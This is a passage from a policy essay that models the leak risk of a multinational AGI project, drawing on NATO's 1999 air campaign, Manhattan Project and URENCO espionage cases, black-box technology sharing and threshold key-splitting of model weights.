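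The first state adds nearly ten percentage points to the chance of a leak, and the ninth adds about four. Late members are as risky as early ones, since each group of 200 people adds the same 0.1 expected leaks. The ninth state adds less to the chance of a leak because the project has probably leaked already. Time has the same effect as staff, so 200 people over ten years are as risky as 400 over five.

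The value of λ matters far more than the number of states. Among Americans with clearances between 1990 and 2015, the known rate was about one new spy a year per three million people. At that rate, the nine-state project with 1,800 people would have a 0.3 per cent chance of a leak in five years. At wartime Los Alamos the rate was at least one in 2,000 a year. At one in 2,000, the same project would have a 99 per cent chance of a leak, and a single-state project with 200 people would have a 39 per cent chance. A project that attracted as much hostile attention as Los Alamos would have to expect leaks from any large workforce, whether it had one member state or nine.

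In the model, admitting a state with 200 extra staff adds 0.1 expected leaks over five years. Membership would improve security overall only if it reduced that state's expected thefts by more than 0.1, for example from 0.15 to below 0.05. If its staff filled existing posts instead of new ones, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

### Where the model fails

People do not leak independently if the same recruiter approaches several of them, as an army captain did with three scientists in Canada. Suppose the leakers in the nine-state project always came in groups of three. The expected number of leakers would still be 0.9, but the expected number of groups would be 0.3, so the chance of any leak would fall from 59 to 26 per cent. The project would lose more in each leak, however, because three people would be leaking.

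Access is also uneven. If only 20 of the 1,800 people could copy the weights, the chance of losing them this way would be about 1 per cent, while hundreds of others could still leak training methods or plans. A new member state might send only a board member and a few officials, who would add a good deal to the risk of losing plans but nothing to the risk of losing the weights. A project would therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of secret.

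Every new state also brings an intelligence service. That service vets the state's staff, so its competence affects their λ. It may contain a spy, as British intelligence did when Philby told Moscow about Gouzenko's defection. It may also question the state's citizens when they return from the project.

Finally, a government can decide to divert what it has received, however few people it sends. Suppose each of eight partner governments had a 2 per cent chance of doing so within five years, another invented figure. The chance that none did would be 0.98 to the power of eight, or about 85 per cent. With 200 staff in all, the combined risk becomes:

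P = 1 − 0.98⁸ × exp(−0.1), or about 23 per cent

Without diversion it was 10 per cent. This part of the risk does rise with the number of states even when the number of people stays the same, and a headcount limit would not reduce it.

### NATO's bombing orders in 1999

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia offers a rough test, because the alliance cut the number of people with access while its membership stayed at 19. When the bombing began on 24 March 1999, about 600 people could read the daily air-tasking orders, which set out the planned missions, on a NATO computer system called Chronos. According to Time's *The Shadow of a Spy*, the same people received information on the alliance's routine patrols over Bosnia. About two weeks after the bombing began, NATO cut the list to 100.

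Both figures are fairly well supported. A military official at NATO's European headquarters admitted to *Time* that "we had information hanging out there". Randle (2000), in *NATO Spy*, reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, also gave 600 as the starting figure.

The evidence for a spy is much weaker. In March 2000 a BBC documentary claimed that, according to a classified American report, the Serbs had seen NATO's orders during the first two weeks. The Irish Times' *NATO rejects US report that Serbs had bombing raid secrets* adds that the report blamed a human source and ruled out hacking. The Serbs allegedly used the information to move soldiers and equipment out of the way. CBS News' *NATO Denies Kosovo Spy Report* (2000) repeats the claim that the Serbs' apparent knowledge changed as soon as NATO distributed its orders differently. But according to Kassman's *NATO Spies*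 (2000), the BBC's correspondent had not seen the report and relied on people who had.

NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the alliance had no evidence of a spy and called the shorter list a routine precaution. A Pentagon spokesman said the American review of the campaign contained no hint of a spy. Hansard (2000) records that the British government asked American and NATO officials about the story and told Parliament that spokesmen for both had denied having any evidence of Serbian espionage at NATO.

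Shea's description of the cut as routine is hard to reconcile with Bacon's account, in which suspicions of a spy arose almost as soon as the bombing started. Shea's main argument was also weak. He said that the Serbs would have shot down more than two aircraft in 38,000 sorties if they had known the plans. RAND's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* gives other reasons for the low losses. NATO jammed Serb radars, towed decoys behind its aircraft and kept its fighters above 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, while the Serbs often left their radars off to protect them. The Serbs could also have used leaked plans to evacuate targets such as barracks, which would not have increased NATO's losses.

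The Serbs had several ways to learn about the raids without a spy. Bacon thought they had probably intercepted telephone calls and deciphered faxes. One theory was that officials had faxed details of the plans to their own capitals. RAND reports that many European fighters lacked encrypted radios, so American controllers often had to tell the pilots about targets and aircraft positions over channels the Serbs could hear. Serb spotters also watched the air bases in Italy.

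American staff were careless as well. Nextgov's *Infosec poses allied communication challenge* (2000) quotes Brigadier General Charles Croom, who had run communications for the US command in Europe, as saying that background chatter among US forces "basically gave the order of battle". Some staff discussed classified matters without switching on the secure telephones on their desks.

A leak from the list cannot explain the Serbs' most spectacular success, shooting down an American F-117 stealth fighter. The United States did not share its stealth flight plans with allies, and Time notes that the plans did not appear in the orders. RAND mentions spotters and the mistake of reportedly flying F-117s along much the same route four nights in a row.

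Bacon said the problem went away when NATO tightened its communications and cut access. Because NATO did both, nobody can tell how much cutting access achieved. Better weather in April also helped more bombs hit their targets. In the simple model, cutting access from 600 people to 100 would reduce expected leaks by five-sixths with all 19 members still in the alliance. But the press accounts do not give the nationalities of the 100, so some states may have lost access altogether.

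If officials did fax details home, the number of states also mattered, because sending them to nineteen capitals gave the Serbs more lines to intercept. Even a loyal official could expose information this way through carelessness. Iain Duncan Smith, the British opposition's defence spokesman, suggested that NATO might have to withhold sensitive information from allies that were not taking part militarily. That would have reduced both the number of states and the number of people receiving it.

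### What researchers advise on sharing

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and these institutes have formed an international network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, writes that sharing information with more actors makes a leak more likely. She states this as a general principle and does not estimate how large the effect is.

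Thurnherr would manage the risk by sorting the information, without shrinking the network. An institute would ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security, and whether the material contained a company's secrets. The default for handling the material would depend on the answers.

| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
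| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, capability forecasts, test results shared after a model's release |
| Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, algorithmic secrets |

Even safety research can be dangerous if it leaks. A tester may have to find a way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use the same method. Thurnherr adds that companies might stop giving information to an institute that shared it too widely, at least where the law did not require them to provide it. A careless member could therefore reduce the other institutes' access, much as Fuchs's exposure hurt British scientists who had done nothing wrong.

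*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Thurnherr co-wrote, considers a harder case, in which the partner is a rival, as China is to the United States. It warns that joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

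They judge that rivals could cooperate more safely on shared protocols and verification than on infrastructure or model testing. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and both sides can agree in advance what the check will reveal. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, by contrast, may involve secrets about the weapons themselves.

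Verification still carries some risk. An inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and defences, and a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues also cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. These devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

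Both papers concern separate national organisations that choose what to send each other. In a joint project, staff from several states would work on the same models, and withholding a subject from one state would mean keeping its staff out of that work. The papers support dividing access by subject, but they do not show that nine states could develop a model together as safely as one.

### How allies get access to powerful models

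Allied governments already face this choice with finished models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that in July 2026 Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models best able to find and exploit security flaws. The leading example, Claude Mythos from the American company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate such models. Washington had switched between export controls and wider allied access through Project Glasswing.

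NATO membership did not bring automatic access. Washington treated allies differently from one another, much as Thurnherr suggests for the most sensitive information. A government can test a model without holding its weights, so admitting another tester may not add anyone who could copy them, but it does add people who know what the model can do and which flaws it has found.

Keeping allies out also carries a risk, because a government that feels excluded has more reason to seek access covertly. European Union institutions openly demanded access to Mythos, and European allies were building defence AI of their own, though neither response is theft.

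## Which safeguards would have stopped these leaks, and what do they cost?

No single safeguard would have stopped all of Fuchs, Nunn May, Maclean and Khan. Strict compartmentalisation would have limited what each of them could give away, but it was the security rule that scientists working under it complained about most. The table gives an assessment of each safeguard, assuming the authorities had applied it properly at the time.

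| Safeguard | Fuchs | Nunn May | Maclean | Khan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting by the host | Perhaps, if Groves had seen the British evidence | Perhaps, if Canada had learned of his party membership | Unlikely; an embassy chooses its own diplomats | Unlikely in 1972; perhaps with a new check in 1974 | Delay, and the loss of useful scientists |
| Compartmentalisation | Only until he moved to Los Alamos | Partly, if it had kept him out of Chicago | Partly; he saw the reports of both expert groups | Yes, if his employers had enforced it | Slower research |
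| Control of subcontractors | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Inspections and paperwork |
| Acting on warnings | Yes, if Britain had acted on MI5's doubts in 1941 | No known warning in time | No known warning during his atomic work | Partly, depending on when FDO acted | Harm to innocent people |
| Black-box supply | No; he was helping to design the equipment | No; he worked in a research laboratory | No; he handled plans | Partly; the Almelo plant would not have held German designs | Dependence on the supplier |

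### Vetting by the host

The Manhattan District looked closely at the foreign scientists it hired itself. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the District's agents often made a second, more thorough check on people who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. Fuchs was German and had just arrived from Britain, but the District relied on the British assurance. A refugee hired by an American laboratory could therefore face a closer check than one sent by Britain.

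A second check might still have let him in. The District was short of trained scientists and weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. Groves recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

Vetting also goes out of date quickly, since even positive vetting, which Britain adopted partly to reassure Washington, covers a person's life only up to the day of the check. Khan had no known link to a weapons programme in 1972. A new check in 1974 would probably not have uncovered his letter to Bhutto, but it would have made an official decide whether he should translate the German papers.

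### What Groves's compartments cost

Groves wrote in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part…* (2025), that he wanted people to understand their own part of the work and nothing more. The District's regulations put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

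Los Alamos was an exception to the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where the senior scientists could discuss one another's problems, because he thought this was necessary to build the bomb. The openness applied only within the laboratory, but Fuchs worked there. Stricter rules within Los Alamos would have reduced what he learned about other groups' work, though he could still have passed on his own calculations.

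The compartment rules drove some scientists away. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at Westinghouse, his former employer. He compared working under the policy to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions. Szilard claimed that compartments delayed uranium-235 by eighteen months. This is the largest estimate of the delay, but nobody has confirmed it.

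About 17 months passed between the Montreal laboratory's opening and the agreement on American help, and work stopped for part of that time. Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. The Nuclear Museum says the lack of American cooperation frustrated the staff, but also that their director, Halban, was a poor administrator.

The restrictions at Montreal gave little protection against Nunn May because he could visit Chicago. Limiting visits would have kept more information from him than withholding research, and would have burdened the partners less.

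Compartments did not prevent ordinary carelessness either. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the people responsible were careless or did not know the rules, and it counts only about a hundred instances of espionage. Compartments limit how much a careless employee can disclose, so these figures do not show that they failed. But the District's agents did not learn about the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

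### Contractors and colleagues

Khan's leak would have been the simplest to prevent. He would not have seen the German designs if someone outside FDO had checked what he was reading against his clearance.

URENCO's governments later agreed rules that would have made this more likely. In 2005 Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which covers their joint work on centrifuges. Its text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), bars people from outside the four countries from seeing information graded confidential or above unless a committee of the four governments agrees unanimously. Under such a rule, Germany could have vetoed Khan's access to its designs.

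The government that produced a secret document may also forbid its partners to copy it, and anyone who holds such documents must count them every year. A country that loses information, or has reasonable grounds to suspect a leak, must promptly tell the others, whereas URENCO's partners had waited years for the Dutch report on Khan.

These rules leave gaps. The nationality restriction does not cover the lowest grade of classified material, which may have included some of the reports Khan took home. It also would not have excluded Fuchs, who was a British citizen by the time he went to America. Counting documents does not show whether someone has copied them. Only the country where a leak happened may prosecute, although the others can submit evidence.

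Acting on a colleague's warning takes less effort than inspecting every contractor. When investigators identified suspected spies at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943, the laboratory dismissed them, and the army drafted some into posts where it could watch them and they saw nothing sensitive. FDO could have moved Khan to other work just as easily when Veerman first raised his suspicions.

Even prompt action may come too late to recover what someone has taken. After the Chicago laboratory dismissed several suspects in 1944, security officials found highly classified papers in the baggage that one of them, a reserve officer, had taken to a military posting in northern Canada.

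Quick action on suspicion also harms innocent people. Oppenheimer eventually named Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at the University of California, as a go-between for Soviet intelligence, and the university dismissed him. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. An employer can reduce this harm by suspending a person's access without dismissing them, and by protecting the colleague who gave the warning.

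### Centrifuges in a black box

France used URENCO's centrifuges without learning how to make them. Areva, the French nuclear company, still enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion in the early 2000s. The European Commission (2004) described Areva's plant as ageing and its technology as outdated and expensive, so Areva had good reason to buy centrifuges, even on strict terms.

*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes an arrangement in which URENCO moved its centrifuge knowledge into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva became an equal owner. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, which URENCO and Areva use to sell enrichment services. In principle, each plant is a black box whose operator has no access to the technology inside. The operator receives enriched uranium and the information it needs to run the plant safely,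 but not the designs or manufacturing methods.

The Treaty of Cardiff requires the governments to ensure that ETC's shareholders do not see classified information merely because they own shares. Areva therefore could not see ETC's classified information, even though it owned half the company.

The same arrangement applies in the United States, where URENCO opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. However, a few people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and URENCO's American subsidiary received some classified design information, because the regulator had to be sure that the plant was safe. Workers who assemble the centrifuges also learn something about them. Hibbs and Rengifo call these exceptions "gray" areas.

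A buyer can still be a major enricher under this secrecy. Orano, Areva's successor, had about 12 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. But it depends on ETC for its machines and improvements to them. The governments also spent time negotiating the arrangement, and the Dutch parliament debated the treaty for two years before ratifying it.

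France and the United States had little reason to copy the centrifuges, since both already had nuclear weapons and knew how to enrich uranium. Their experience does not show that a black box would stop a country as determined as Pakistan was in the 1970s. A black box also does not prevent leaks from the manufacturer, because ETC's own engineers have to know the designs. Khan and the three Germans who helped Iraq each worked for a firm that helped develop centrifuges.

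A skilled user may also work out what the supplier has withheld, as the Americans expected Montreal's chemists to do with plutonium.

### Using a model without holding it

An AI project could treat its models in much the same way. Member states would send questions to a model and receive answers, while the weights stayed on the project's computers. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement for cooperative countries outside the project. Most members would need little more for everyday use.

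This black box leaks more than a centrifuge plant does, because a rival can imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The project could limit how many questions members ask and watch for suspicious patterns, but strict limits would make the model less useful to honest members. Members that wanted to study the model's safety would have the most reason to object to the black box, since some tests require access to the model's inner workings.

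Inside the project, most researchers could work through software that hides the weights, as RAND recommends for its third security level. The few people with direct access would become obvious targets for recruitment. The project could require two of them to approve any copying, so a thief would have to recruit both. Each approval would take time, and the delays would add up during a training run that kept failing.

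A single secured site would make these rules easier to enforce. Guards could search people for storage devices, and the project could keep the computers holding the weights off outside networks. The idea has political support in the United States. A congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). But searches at the gate do not reveal what someone has memorised, and four spies worked at Los Alamos even though it was guarded.

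One site would also put the weights under the control of whichever state hosted it. To avoid this, Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding states, and give every founder's leaders access to a switch that could shut the data centres down. Using more sites protects against the host but requires more guards and technicians, which makes theft by others easier. In footnotes to *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

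### Splitting the key among nine states

Forethought would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that six of the nine founding states had to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The newsletter version suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing. In practice, the project could encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key.

The technique relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The project chooses the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one person alone cannot. To require six people, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic so that five points reveal nothing about the secret.

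Suppose each of the nine states has a 5 per cent chance of losing what it holds to a thief, independently of the others. If every state had a full copy of the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − 0.95⁹ = about 37 per cent

If the thief needed six parts of the key, there would be 84 possible sets of six states to steal them from. The chance of losing six or more parts would be:

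84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³ + three much smaller terms = about 0.0000012, or roughly one in a million

Requiring more parts makes theft harder but also makes the project more likely to be locked out of its own model. The last column below assumes that each state also has a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to provide its part.

| Parts needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the project cannot get enough |
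|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | Almost none |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 of 9 | About 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 9 of 9 | Almost none | 37% |

The 5 per cent figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in shared software exposed all nine parts, the total risk would be about 1 per cent, nearly 9,000 times the calculated figure. Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes and already exchange sensitive information. A thief who obtained all five of their parts would need only one more, and would have about a 19 per cent chance of getting it from the other four states.

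The arrangement also protects the weights only while they are encrypted. The project has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the computers may then be able to copy them. Forethought's proposal includes the condition "if technically feasible". A split key would work best for backup copies and for models the project had stopped using, for example during a pause. It would give much less protection to a model in daily use, and none to the training methods that researchers remember.

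Any four states could block decryption by withholding their parts, which might prevent a reckless decision but could also stop the project from using the model in an emergency. Equal parts would also conflict with Forethought's voting rules, which would let the United States block any major decision, because six other founders could combine their parts without it. If the project made the American part compulsory, the United States alone could lock out everyone else.

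### Speed, talent and trust

A project can lose its lead over rivals through theft or through delays caused by its own security rules. Suppose it has a six-month lead and needs two years to build its next model. Rules that lengthened the work by a quarter would add six months and use up the whole lead, as a theft might. If only the lead mattered, such rules would be worth having only if a theft was otherwise certain. Rules that added one month would be worth having if they reduced the chance of theft by at least 17 percentage points. A project that also feared misuse of a stolen model should accept a longer delay.

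Strict rules may also put off researchers the project needs, as they put off Condon. Forethought expects an international project to have an advantage here, because leading American researchers might accept "arduous" security more readily than they would in a purely national project. That is plausible for people who worry about one government controlling AGI, but Forethought offers no evidence for it. Restrictions by nationality would be particularly damaging because so many researchers in the field are foreign-born.

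Secrecy between partners can damage trust even when security justifies it, as British complaints about compartmentalisation showed. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a forum post, notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Some of that secrecy later harmed Britain, because Congress did not know about the wartime agreements on nuclear cooperation when it passed the McMahon Act, which restricted sharing.

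A joint AI project could avoid some of this distrust by telling members in advance which subjects it would withhold and why. It could also apply the same limits to host and partner staff, since limits on partner staff alone would have missed three of the four known spies at Los Alamos.
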